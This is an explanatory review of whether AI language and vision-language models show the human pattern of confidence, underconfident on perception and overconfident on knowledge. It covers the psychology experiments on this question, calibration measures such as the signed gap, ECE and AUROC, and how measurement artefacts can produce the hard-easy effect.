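# Confidence in perception, recall and reasoning: do AI models show the human pattern?

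## What counts as seeing, recalling and reasoning, and how is confidence scored?

In psychology and machine learning, confidence is the probability that a person or model assigns, explicitly or implicitly, to its own answer being correct. To measure it, psychologists ask people many questions, have them state after each one how sure they are as a percentage, and compare these percentages with the share of correct answers. Over several decades, they have often found people underconfident about what they see and overconfident about what they know or infer. They have argued for nearly as long about whether this reflects two kinds of judgment or only the difficulty of the questions, since overconfidence tends to grow as questions get harder (the hard-easy effect).

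A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When asked, it will also give a percentage for how confident it is in its answer, as will a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Are those percentages wrong in the same way as people's, too low for what is in a picture and too high for facts and for answers that require reasoning?

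Someone who reads "90% sure" at the end of a model's reply has to decide whether to check the answer. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) points out that people increasingly use language models as advisers, and can rely on them to the right degree only if the models convey their uncertainty well. The stated figures are often inaccurate. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on questions about academic knowledge, school arithmetic and common misconceptions. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of exactly 95 on 42% of the questions and got 85% of those right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% and got 79% of those right. A reader could learn to subtract ten or twenty points, but only if the error stays the same across different kinds of question.

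### Five kinds of task

The terms "seeing" and "knowing" are imprecise. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) describes Robyn Dawes's 1980 proposal that people are overconfident on general-knowledge questions but not on perceptual ones. Many theories of perception don't allow such a strict division, and in 1988 Gideon Keren proposed instead that overconfidence decreases as tasks become more "perceptionlike". A scale like this is also useful for AI models.

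| Kind of task | Example | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory discrimination | Which of two patches has the higher contrast? | The stimulus alone |
| Naming a picture | What animal is in this photograph? | The image and a stored name |
| Recognising an answer as true | "Canberra is the capital of Australia": true or false? | A stored fact, with the answer supplied |
| Recalling a fact | What is the capital of Australia? | A stored fact, with nothing supplied |
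| Working out an answer | Given four clues, which of five people sits in the middle? | Several steps |

Discrimination and picture-naming are perceptual tasks because the answer is in the stimulus. Recognising and recalling a fact both count as recall tasks because they need only a stored fact and little or no inference. Someone who guesses gets half the true-or-false recognition questions right, but almost none of the open recall questions. Tasks that require working out the answer are reasoning tasks.

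Existing experiments cover most of the range from perception to reasoning. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, showed people two circles of dots for 700 milliseconds and asked which held more. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, gave vision-language models a similar task with contrast, size and shape. To test reasoning, Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 500 problems from a mathematics forum and 400 logic puzzles, and compared them with 750 trivia questions that tested factual recall. A task that includes an image can still test reasoning rather than perception. Kumaran and colleagues classify questions about whether a scene has equal numbers of two kinds of object as complex visual reasoning, which seems right because answering them requires counting and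 then comparing.

### Which city is larger?

Human and machine studies diverge in the middle of the scale. A typical question in the human literature is "Which city has more inhabitants, Hyderabad or Islamabad?" Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that for most people this is not a test of memory, though it looks like one, and they set out the steps people take to answer it.

On their account, a person tries memory first. Someone who recalls that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 can answer "Bonn" with 100% confidence. But they cite an estimate, based on people's own accounts of how they reached their answers, that memory and elementary logic settle only about 19% of general-knowledge questions. When memory fails, the person looks for a cue that goes with size, such as whether a city has a football team in the top national league. In West Germany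 in 1988/89, when only one city of a pair had such a team, that city was the larger in 91% of cases. The cue therefore supplies both the answer, the city with the team, and the confidence, about 91%. If no cue applies, the person guesses and says 50%. The question thus calls for an inference, which is a large part of why general knowledge was classed as "cognitive" rather than perceptual.

Not every psychologist classifies it that way. Mazancieux and colleagues put general-knowledge questions, such as "What is the largest department in France?", under semantic memory, and used a separate task for mentally manipulating letters and numbers. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* has people judge which of two countries has more inhabitants and labels this a knowledge task. Kumaran and colleagues gave language models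 city-population pairs and called the task a memory-based decision.

There is some justification for applying the memory label to a model. When asked for a bare answer, a model can produce "Bonn" in one step, with no written working, much as it would name an animal in a photograph. But a single step can involve more than one process. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten open models, of 1 to 32 billion parameters, on pairs of cities, rivers, mountains and seven other sorts of thing. They asked each model to compare the two items in a pair, and separately asked it for the numerical value of each item. Ranking the pair by the model's own numbers gave the right answer more often than its direct comparison did, so the models often had knowledge that they didn't use when comparing.

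Three surface cues accounted for much of the difference: which item came first in the question, which was more popular, and which appears more often in text near words like "longest". Order had a large effect in the smallest models. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. Larger models relied more on the stored numbers, and writing out their reasoning increased this reliance in models of every size.

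The popularity cue closely resembles one on Gigerenzer and colleagues' list, which is whether a person has heard of one city but not the other. A small model answering in one step may therefore be doing roughly what they say a person does when memory fails, with an added bias towards one of the two positions in the question. A larger model that writes out both populations is recalling them and then comparing them. The question is the same in each case, but neither "memory" nor "inference" describes all these ways of answering it.

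A question about a single fact, like the capital of Australia, is easier to classify as recall. But Kale's models were prompted to write out their reasoning before answering trivia questions (chain-of-thought prompting), so even answering a recall question can involve written reasoning. Anyone comparing people and models therefore has to specify the task and whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

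### Two ways to get a confidence from a model

The simple way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model then writes out its stated confidence, usually as a number from 0 to 100. Researchers ask at different moments. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, had models answer a trivia question and give their confidence as a percentage in the same reply. Kale asked once before the model attempted the problem and again afterwards, when he showed the model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was correct.

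The other way is to look at the numbers behind the text. Before it writes each token, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the answer to a two-option question is the letter A or B, a researcher can read off the two logits and compute

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = logit of A − logit of B.

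A logit difference of 2.2 gives 90%, and a difference of zero gives 50%. This is internal confidence, a figure taken from the probabilities or logits that the model assigns to possible answers, without asking it how sure it is. Kumaran and colleagues use the logit difference itself. When they want a probability, they first divide the difference by a constant fitted on a separate set of trials. This can make the percentages match the accuracy much better, and it does not change the order of the answers from least to most confident.

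Open questions have no single answer letter whose probability can be read. In one alternative method, called P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". Steyvers and Peters class this as an implicit measure because the model never states its level of confidence, although the method does require a second question.

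Most leading commercial models don't expose their logits to outside users (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Comes from Experience*), and Kale gives this kind of restricted access as the reason for using stated confidence. Evidence on the strongest models is therefore mostly about what they write, while evidence on internal confidence comes mostly from open models. The two kinds of confidence aren't interchangeable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared them on 30 open models and eight classification tasks and found an average item-level correlation of 0.135, which is close to zero.

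### Three scores, and ten answers

An answerer is well calibrated if confidence agrees with accuracy: of the answers given 80%, 80% are right. The plainest measure of a departure from this is the signed gap,

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy,

with accuracy as the share of answers that are right. A positive result is overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues score their human subjects this way, and the sum works just as well for a model.

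Subtracting accuracy from confidence requires a scale on which the numbers are probabilities. A guess on a two-option question is right half the time, so Gigerenzer and colleagues used a scale from 50% to 100%. Mazancieux and colleagues told participants that 0% meant a guess. They then dropped their plan to subtract accuracy from confidence, because they could not tell whether a person who answered 0% meant "no better than chance" or "certainly wrong".

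Machine-learning papers more often report the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, ten equal bins being a common choice. In each bin take the distance between mean confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign, and average over the bins according to how many answers each one holds:

ECE = Σ (n(k) / N) × |conf(k) − acc(k)|

Here n(k) is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, and conf(k) and acc(k) are the mean confidence and the accuracy in that bin. A perfect score is zero. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports scores of 0.053 for a human tester over 200 questions, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.169 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.

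Neither score measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

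Ten answers are enough to show how the scores differ. Suppose nine are right and one is wrong, so accuracy is 0.9, and the confidence figures follow one of three patterns.

| Confidence on the ten answers | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% on the nine right answers, 99% on the wrong one | +0.099 | 0.099 | 1 |
| 80% on five right answers, 100% on the other four right answers and the wrong one | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

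The constant 90% is perfectly calibrated, since about one answer in ten is wrong, but it doesn't help the reader find the wrong one. The 100-and-99 pattern follows an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). A reader could use it to find the error every time, but anyone who took "99% sure" literally would be badly misled about that answer. In the mixed pattern, average confidence equals accuracy, but the figures are wrong at both confidence levels and the one error is among the answers marked certain.

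In practice, some models give nearly constant confidence but are not well calibrated. Cacioli tested seven small open models on recall with 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of their confidence figures were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a figure below 50. The models answered roughly 59% to 76% of the questions correctly. Their AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and this modest success depended on the few answers where their confidence varied.

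AUROC can mislead when comparing tasks. Servajean and Servajean stress that how well confidence can sort right answers from wrong ones depends partly on how well the answerer does the task, so a higher AUROC on pictures than on puzzles need not mean better self-assessment. They recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology that corrects for this in two-choice tasks.

ECE and the signed gap are closely related. Leave the sign in when averaging over the bins and the result is the signed gap itself:

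overconfidence = Σ (n(k) / N) × (conf(k) − acc(k))

When the gap is calculated, overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another. ECE uses the absolute size of each bin's error, so nothing cancels, and ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap. ECE equals the size of the gap when every bin errs in the same direction or has no error. In the mixed pattern above, the bins are off by 0.2 in opposite directions, so the gap is zero and ECE is 0.20. If all the answers fall in a single bin, ECE must equal the size of the gap. This matters for models because Dai and Wang found that the three values each model reported most often made up 78% to 92% of its confidence reports. They also warn that ECE becomes unreliable when most bins are nearly empty.

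*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model had an accuracy of 0.909 and a mean P(True) of 0.776 on 99 trivia questions. The gap is −0.133 and the ECE is 0.1333. Since these are equal in size, rounding aside, the model was underconfident in every bin where its confidence and accuracy differed. The ECE alone doesn't distinguish this result from overconfidence of 13 points.

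Many papers report only ECE, which doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. This is a serious gap for a comparison with the human pattern, which is about that direction. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore reports stated confidence minus accuracy alongside calibration error. The direction can sometimes be worked out from accuracy and ECE alone. In one of that paper's results, the small model Gemma-3-4B is right on 15.7% of questions and has an ECE of 0.783 for stated confidence. Underconfidence in a bin can't exceed the accuracy in that bin, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.157 of the ECE, and overconfidence must account for at least 0.626. This method doesn't work when accuracy is nearer the middle and ECE is smaller.

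## Are people underconfident about what they see and overconfident about what they know?

Studies of people, unlike many studies of models, usually report whether confidence was too high or too low. In perception research, the philosopher Charles Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow asked observers to judge very small differences in sensation as early as 1884, and Fullerton and Cattell did the same in 1892. Observers who felt they were only guessing were right well over half the time. Bjorkman, Juslin and Winman (1995), in *Reply to William R. Ferrell's paper*, put the rate in experiments of this kind at two right answers for every wrong one.

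Many of these early observers gave their confidence as a letter, such as "a" for certain and "d" for a guess, so only the two ends of the scale can be converted to percentages. Baranski and Petrusic went back over the results in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (1994) and found accuracy far above chance for "guess" and close to 100% for "certain", which suggests underconfidence. In 1957 J. K. Adams briefly showed people 40 words under varying levels of light and asked for their confidence as a percentage. They too were clearly underconfident.

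Dawes made the first direct comparison of confidence in perception and knowledge in 1980. He thought that people overrate their intellects but don't realise how accurate their senses are. As Baranski and Petrusic summarise his experiments, people were overconfident on a knowledge task but on only one of four perceptual tasks, judging which of two tones lasted longer. They were right on 80% of trials when the second tone was longer and 63% when the first was, and were overconfident only in the latter case. Koriat (2011), in *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, considers Dawes's results broadly supportive of his idea but inconclusive, and Keren's 1988 results clearer. Keren found overconfidence on general knowledge but not on a standard eyesight test, in which people look for the gap in a broken ring. However, underconfidence on the eyesight test was smaller at the harder of two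 acuity levels, so difficulty seemed to affect confidence in perception too.

### Weights, rectangles and lines

In 1993 Bjorkman, Juslin and Winman, at Uppsala University, made the stronger claim that people are underconfident about sensory comparisons, whether hard or easy. They had people compare pairs of weights or rectangles and rate their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. On all four sets of stimuli, confidence was 11 to 15 percentage points below accuracy.

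Baranski and Petrusic suspected that the comparisons had been too easy to produce overconfidence. They argued that if difficulty alone could turn underconfidence into overconfidence within one perceptual task, a major reason for treating perception and knowledge differently would disappear.

In the first experiment, ten graduate students looked at two short vertical lines, one on each side of a central marker, and judged which was nearer to the marker or which was farther from it. Five could take their time and the other five had 450 milliseconds. They rated their confidence from 0% to 100%, with 50% for a guess and lower figures for answers they now thought were wrong. The unhurried group got 98% of the easiest comparisons right, with an average confidence of 91%, and 80% of the hardest right, with an average confidence of 78%. The hurried group got 62% of the hardest comparisons right,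 with an average confidence of 75%.

A second experiment, with 20 undergraduates, dropped the deadline and made the distances harder to tell apart. In a third, ten graduate students saw a small square for 50 milliseconds and said whether the gap in its outline was on the left or the right. The table compares the results of these two experiments with those for weights and rectangles. The figures for lines come from the half of the undergraduates who weren't told whether each answer was right.

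| Task | Source | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, easy | Bjorkman and colleagues | 88.5 | 76.7 | −11.8 |
| Weights, hard | Bjorkman and colleagues | 78.2 | 66.7 | −11.5 |
| Rectangles, easy | Bjorkman and colleagues | 74.7 | 60.2 | −14.5 |
| Rectangles, hard | Bjorkman and colleagues | 66.7 | 54.8 | −11.9 |
| Lines, easy | Baranski and Petrusic | 88.7 | 81.0 | −7.7 |
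| Lines, moderate | Baranski and Petrusic | 76.6 | 77.9 | +1.3 |
| Lines, hard | Baranski and Petrusic | 58.9 | 75.8 | +16.9 |
| Gap in a square, easy | Baranski and Petrusic | 78.0 | 77.2 | −0.8 |
| Gap in a square, moderate | Baranski and Petrusic | 71.1 | 75.5 | +4.4 |
| Gap in a square, hard | Baranski and Petrusic | 63.4 | 73.0 | +9.6 |

The hard-easy effect appears with the lines and squares but not with the weights and rectangles. The two laboratories' results also differ where accuracy is nearly the same, and by too much for difficulty to explain. People judging the hard rectangles got 67% right with an average confidence of 55%, barely above a guess, so they were 12 points underconfident. People looking for the gap in its hardest positions got 63% right with an average confidence of 73%, so they were 10 points overconfident.

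Baranski and Petrusic left out trials with confidence below 50%, which raises average confidence. In the squares experiment this removed only 8 of 3,200 trials, so it doesn't explain the overconfidence there. A purely visual task can therefore produce clear overconfidence, even though the older studies and the Uppsala experiments mostly found underconfidence. Baranski and Petrusic later compared perception with general knowledge and, according to Koriat, found a comparable hard-easy effect in both.

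### Noise in the observer, misleading cues in the world

The Uppsala group explained underconfidence with subjective distance theory. It builds on 1927 work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who treated the nervous system as noisy, so that the same two weights feel slightly different each time a person compares them. In this theory, confidence rises with how far apart the two things seem at that moment.

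An invented example shows where the underconfidence comes from. Suppose the perceived difference varies from trial to trial around a true difference of 1, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The person answers correctly whenever the perceived difference is above zero, which happens 84% of the time. They say "50%" when the perceived difference is smaller than 1 in either direction, and "100%" otherwise. Because the distribution is centred on the correct side of zero, 72% of the answers given with 50% confidence are right. Mean confidence across all trials is 76%, eight points below accuracy.

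For general knowledge, the group used a different explanation, close to that of Gigerenzer and colleagues, in which errors come from cues that are usually reliable but fail for the question at hand. Suppose that when only one of two cities has a top football team, that city is the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who relies on this cue and is 91% sure of the answer will be well calibrated if the questions are a fair sample of such pairs. General-knowledge tests often aren't a fair sample. If the question setter prefers pairs with a surprising answer, the cue fails more often than it does in the world, and people who still say 91% will be overconfident. On this account, the choice of questions causes the overconfidence, and people may judge quite accurately how far to trust a cue.

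Juslin tested this by comparing a random set of questions with a selected one. Bjorkman and colleagues report that people were overconfident on the selected set but well calibrated on the random set, and that other experiments also found good calibration on random questions. Critics soon replied that the random sets were also easier, so the comparison couldn't separate the effect of how the questions were chosen from the effect of their difficulty.

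The two explanations also imply different patterns of error across people. Noise in one person's nervous system is unrelated to noise in another's, so when several people judge the same pair of weights, their mistakes should be independent. But people who live in the same world rely on much the same cues, so a misleading question should mislead many of them. Bjorkman and colleagues therefore expected misleading items to be hard to find in a strictly sensory task, and cited data showing independent responses.

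Baranski and Petrusic had already found a misleading item. In their second experiment, one line was 296 pixels to the left of a marker and the other was 300 pixels to the right. People correctly judged which was farther only 26% of the time, but their average confidence was 78%. When the longer distance was on the left, they were correct 87% of the time, with an average confidence of 80%. The left line looked farther away than it was, and people didn't realize this.

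Koriat then looked for shared mistakes systematically, asking people which of two lines was longer and which of two shapes covered more area. People were more confident in an answer when more of the others chose it, whether or not it was correct. He had found the same with general-knowledge questions, and concluded that a single process can explain confidence in both: people in effect consider the item several times, and are more confident the more consistently they reach the same answer. The Uppsala group could reply that comparing the areas of two shapes takes more than sensation, and Koriat himself says that his account suits perceptual tasks particularly when they need some processing beyond the senses. But that reply would limit the group's claim about perception to a small set of very simple comparisons.

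Gigerenzer and colleagues applied the same theory to knowledge and perception. They predicted overconfidence for perceptual illusions, but not for perceptual tasks that weren't chosen to mislead. Baranski and Petrusic object that, in their results, people were underconfident on easy comparisons, which the theory doesn't allow for, and overconfident on hard ones that were not illusions. When comparing distances of 69 and 70 pixels, people were right 67% of the time with the longer distance on the left and 55% with it on the right, and were about 78% confident both times. Both accuracy figures are above chance, so Baranski and Petrusic don't count this pair as an illusion. But the gap between the two figures suggests that a weaker form of the same left-right bias affected people's answers.

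### Can one model do for both?

Ferrell (1995) criticized subjective distance theory in *A model for realism of confidence judgments*. He pointed out that the theory was part of a more general model that he and McGoey had published in 1980, and that the general model doesn't predict underconfidence. As in subjective distance theory, an answer in this model depends on an internal quantity. The person divides the range of that quantity into zones, each with its own confidence, and the model's prediction depends on where the person puts the cutoffs between zones.

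If the invented observer above keeps the same cutoffs but faces a harder comparison, with a true difference of 0.25 instead of 1, accuracy falls to 60%. Mean confidence falls only to 67%, so the observer is now seven points overconfident. The "guesses" are still right more than half the time (56%). The same cutoffs therefore produce underconfidence on the easy comparison and overconfidence on the hard one. Ferrell attributed the hard-easy effect to people not moving their cutoffs enough when the task changes. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the internal quantity comes from the eyes or from memory, and Ferrell reported that the model fits both kinds of judgment.

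Bjorkman and colleagues agreed that their model doesn't predict general underconfidence on its own. They had also assumed that the surplus of right answers among guesses carries over to higher levels of confidence. They thought this reasonable because people in the old experiments who said they were certain had nearly always been right.

Their main objection was that Ferrell's model attributes overconfidence on hard questions to cutoffs that are too generous, without explaining why people set them there. The model therefore describes the hard-easy effect but doesn't explain it. Fixed cutoffs also fail to reproduce the Uppsala data, where underconfidence stayed at about 12 to 15 points while accuracy ranged from 67% to 89%. The cue-based account had predicted the results for Juslin's random and selected questions in advance, whereas Ferrell's model needed cutoffs estimated from the data. These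 are good objections to Ferrell's explanation, but they are weaker as an argument for two models, because the added assumption about higher levels of confidence is no better explained than Ferrell's cutoffs.

Bjorkman and colleagues admitted that both sides' models left too much to be determined by the data. In 1997 Juslin and Olsson proposed a more detailed one, the sensory sampling model. As *When Learning is Detrimental* (Olsson and Juslin, 1999) describes it, a person comparing two lines takes a series of noisy impressions of the difference and keeps the last few in mind. The decision follows the average of these impressions, but confidence is the share that agree with the decision. Since averaging removes much of the noise, the decision is more likely to be right than the confidence suggests. If each impression favours the correct line 70% of the time and the person averages ten, the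 decision will be right about 95% of the time, while confidence will be only about 70%.

In this model, underconfidence shrinks when the two stimuli are almost identical, when the person has to hurry, and when a bias such as "left looks farther" distorts every impression. Baranski and Petrusic found examples of overconfidence in all three situations.

Olsson and Juslin tested the effect of bias with 24 participants. One group said which of two lines was longer. The other saw a single line and said whether it was longer or shorter than a Swedish 20-krona note, which they had to remember, so their task falls between seeing and knowing. At the start, the two-line group was right 79% of the time and 67% confident. The banknote group was right 64% of the time and 70% confident, because most of them remembered the note as shorter than it is. After four rounds of feedback on each answer, the banknote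 group was right 76% of the time and still 70% confident. Correcting their memory had turned slight overconfidence, within the margin of error, into underconfidence of seven points.

The sampling model predicted this change, but Ferrell's account fits it about as well, because confidence stayed the same while the task became easier for them.

The best evidence that people's confidence differs between perception and knowledge is a 1998 analysis by Juslin, Olsson and Winman, which combined 21 sensory tasks with 44 inference tasks. Olsson and Juslin report that people were more underconfident on the sensory tasks, even after a statistical adjustment for accuracy. They also note that when people get 70% to 80% of answers right, they usually show almost no overconfidence or underconfidence on general-knowledge tasks, but were underconfident by ten points on Olsson and Juslin's own line comparisons.

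Olsson and Juslin say that this refutes both Ferrell's view and Baranski and Petrusic's. It counts against the view that only difficulty matters, but the result depends on which sensory tasks go into the average. Results for tasks with lines and squares, like Baranski and Petrusic's, look much more like those for general knowledge, with a gap close to zero when 77% or 78% of answers are right. *Decision making and memory* (2001) criticizes the sampling model, arguing that its limited memory for past impressions fits badly with the decision process attached to it.

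### Which senses, and which people?

Most of these experiments used vision. Stankov and Pallier compared all five senses in 2002 and concluded that only visual stimuli consistently produce underconfidence, as reported by Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues (2002) in *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments*. Stankov, Pallier and colleagues (2012) repeated the comparison in *Perceptual underconfidence*, subtitled "a conceptual illusion", with nine perceptual tasks from different senses and two complex cognitive tasks. Again, not all the perceptual tasks produced underconfidence. Dawes's tones fit the 2002 conclusion, but the Uppsala weights are a counterexample, since people were as underconfident about those as about rectangles. The focus on vision matters little for a comparison with vision-language models, because their perceptual tasks are visual.

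The same researchers also found that some people tend to give high confidence on whatever task they do and others low confidence, which complicates any general pattern. Pallier and colleagues gave 520 US Air Force recruits eight tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, visualisation and abstract reasoning, and gave 107 other people a mixture of perceptual and cognitive tests. They found evidence of this tendency in both experiments. In the second, it held across the perceptual and cognitive tests, and personality and ability explained little of it. They also cite earlier work in which up to 30% of the participants went against the average, being underconfident on a test where most people were overconfident, or the reverse.

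The averages for perception and knowledge can therefore differ even when many individuals don't show the difference. For the same reason, comparing the same people on two tasks shows the effect of the task more clearly than comparing two separate groups. Much of the older evidence compares separate groups from separate laboratories, which may explain some of the disagreement between Uppsala and Ottawa.

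Confidence in perception also depends on features of the stimulus that don't affect accuracy. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) reviews more than 50 studies from the last 15 years in which one condition gave higher confidence with equal or lower accuracy. In one of them, people saw two overlaid gratings, tilted left and right, and judged which had the higher contrast. They were more confident, but no more accurate, when both gratings had high contrast. Perception is therefore unlikely to have a single level of overconfidence or underconfidence. Rahnev adds that a gap between average confidence and accuracy may only reflect a general preference for high or low ratings.

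### Measuring confidence without asking for it

Researchers can avoid that problem by inferring confidence from what people do. In *Dissociating Confidence Bias and Confidence Noise in Perceptual and Knowledge-Based Decisions*, Lisi, Pabst and Wood (2025) had people make two choices in a row, each between a pair of options. In the perceptual task they chose which of two patches had more dots, and in the knowledge task they chose which of two countries had the higher GDP per person. The correct option in the second pair was on the right-hand side if the first answer was correct, and on the left if it was wrong. Participants knew this rule, and each correct choice earned them an entry in a lottery for a £50 voucher. Someone who felt sure of their first answer therefore had good reason to favour the right-hand option in the second pair.

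For an ideal decision-maker, the size of that lean follows from the confidence in the first answer:

θ = √2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − 2c)

Here c is the confidence that the first answer was right, σ is the noise in the person's judgments, erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function, and θ is the point at which the person switches from choosing left to choosing right. If c is 0.5, θ is zero and there is no lean. If c is 0.9, θ is −1.28σ, so the second pair has to favour the left by 1.28 times the noise before the person should choose left. Lisi and colleagues could therefore estimate people's confidence from how far they leaned, without asking them to rate it.

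They looked for two kinds of error, confidence bias and confidence noise. They define confidence bias as the noise a person assumes in their own judgments divided by the actual noise. A value above 1 means the person is underconfident, because they think their judgments are less reliable than they are. Confidence noise is random variation, from one trial to the next, in the person's estimate of their own reliability.

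In the first new study, 21 people did 150 trials of the GDP task. In the second, 23 people did 250 trials each of the GDP and dot tasks, and 14 of them also judged which of two foods had more calories. Across these and two earlier studies, people were more underconfident in perceptual tasks (p = 0.013) than in knowledge tasks, where confidence bias was smaller or absent. Knowledge tasks had more confidence noise (p < 0.001). The calorie task seemed to mix features of both kinds, which is reasonable because people saw pictures of the foods but needed knowledge about them to judge their calories.

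This is a strong design for the question, despite the small samples. Many of the same people did both tasks, the new studies adjusted difficulty to each person's performance, and nobody had to choose a percentage. Lisi and colleagues conclude that their results challenge theories in which a single process produces all confidence. The results support only half of the traditional contrast, because people were underconfident about dots but weren't clearly overconfident about GDP, only less consistent.

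### What "the human pattern" can fairly mean

The evidence indicates that, at similar accuracy, people tend to be less confident about simple visual comparisons than about general-knowledge questions. This difference is an average over people and tasks, and Baranski and Petrusic's experiments show that some visual tasks don't follow it. It also doesn't mean that people are always underconfident about what they see and overconfident about what they know. They can be very overconfident about a hard visual comparison and well calibrated on a fair sample of general-knowledge questions.

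A fair test of a model therefore has to compare the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on perceptual and knowledge tasks where its accuracy is about the same. A model that is overconfident on both, but less so on the perceptual task, still shows the relative pattern.

The human studies also cover less than "seeing, recalling and reasoning". In most of the visual tasks, people tell apart lines, shapes or dots, which is very different from naming what is in a photograph. Most of the knowledge tasks are two-choice questions like the one about city size, so they provide little evidence about simply recalling a fact and even less about working out an answer in several steps.

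## Does difficulty explain the difference, in people and in language models?

In Ferrell's account, the confidence of an observer with fixed cutoffs rises and falls with their accuracy, but by less. If a study's perceptual tasks are easier than its knowledge tasks, anyone whose confidence behaves this way will look underconfident about what they see and overconfident about what they know, even if they judge both kinds of task the same way.

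A straight line makes the argument exact. Let p be the accuracy on a set of questions, and suppose that

mean confidence = m + b(p − m).

Here m is the accuracy at which confidence is exactly right, and b is how far confidence moves when accuracy moves by one point. Subtracting p from both sides gives

overconfidence = (1 − b)(m − p).

If b is 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy is always zero. If b is below 1, the gap is positive when accuracy is below m and negative when accuracy is above m. With m = 0.8 and b = 0.4, someone who gets 95% right has a mean confidence of 86% and is 9 points underconfident. Someone who gets 55% right has a mean confidence of 70% and is 15 points overconfident.

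If the same person got 90% of eyesight trials and 65% of trivia questions right, they would be 6 points underconfident about the eyesight trials and 9 points overconfident about the trivia. Difficulty alone would produce the human pattern. The kind of task matters only if m or b differs between perception and knowledge, so that confidence differs even when accuracy is equal. For example, if m were 0.7 for perception and 0.8 for knowledge, a person who got 75% right on both would be 3 points underconfident about perception and 3 points overconfident about knowledge.

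This line is only an illustration, and some data don't fit it. The people who compared weights at Uppsala were about 12 points underconfident at both levels of difficulty, so fitting their data requires a b close to 1 and a constant subtracted from confidence. By contrast, b is about 0.17 for the line judgments in Baranski and Petrusic's second experiment.

### What noise can do by itself

Random error alone can push b below 1. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data, depending on how they grouped the answers. They reproduced the result with a model in which people start from a true judgment and random error alters the figure they report.

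For example, a person might answer 200 questions, 100 easy and 100 hard. On the easy ones they have good grounds to be 90% sure, and they get 90 right. On the hard ones they have grounds to be 60% sure, and they get 60 right. But one time in four they mistakenly report 60% instead of 90%, or 90% instead of 60%. Their mean confidence is then 82.5% on the easy questions, 7.5 points too low, and 67.5% on the hard questions, 7.5 points too high. These slips alone give the line an m of 0.75 and a b of 0.5.

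If we sort the same 200 answers by the confidence the person reported, the answers marked 90% are right only 82.5% of the time. A researcher would therefore find underconfidence by looking at easy questions and overconfidence by looking at very confident answers, but neither result is evidence of a bias in how the person thinks.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that psychologists had built theories on the hard-easy effect without allowing for the ways measurement can produce it. They described two such ways besides this kind of regression.

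One distortion comes from the ends of the confidence scale. On a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who gets every answer right can't be overconfident, and someone who gets half right can't be underconfident. Random variation in how people use the scale therefore lowers average confidence at the top and raises it at the bottom. Juslin and colleagues estimated from almost 40,000 responses that this variation has a standard deviation of about 14 points. That alone would make people 6 points overconfident when they get half the questions right and 6 points underconfident when they get them all right.

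Juslin and colleagues call the other problem linear dependency. It arises because accuracy enters the calculation twice, as the measure of difficulty and as part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a person's true accuracy and mean confidence are both 75% on four quizzes, but by luck in the choice of questions they score 80% on two and 70% on the other two. They then seem 5 points underconfident on the "easy" quizzes and 5 points overconfident on the "hard" ones. The solution, which Juslin and colleagues took from a 1999 paper by Klayman and others, is to split the questions in half and measure difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other.

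They applied these corrections in a review of studies that used two-choice general-knowledge questions. The review covered 95 sets of results for questions that researchers had selected and 35 for questions drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the countries in the world. They had the raw data needed for the corrections for only 17 sets, all from their own laboratory and all using randomly drawn questions. The last column of the table shows their slopes converted into the b of the line above.

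| Data | Points of overconfidence lost per added point of accuracy | Equivalent b |
|---|---|---|
| Selected questions, 95 sets | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Random questions, 35 sets | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Random questions, own laboratory, 17 sets | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| The same 17, corrected for scale ends | 0.41 | 0.59 |
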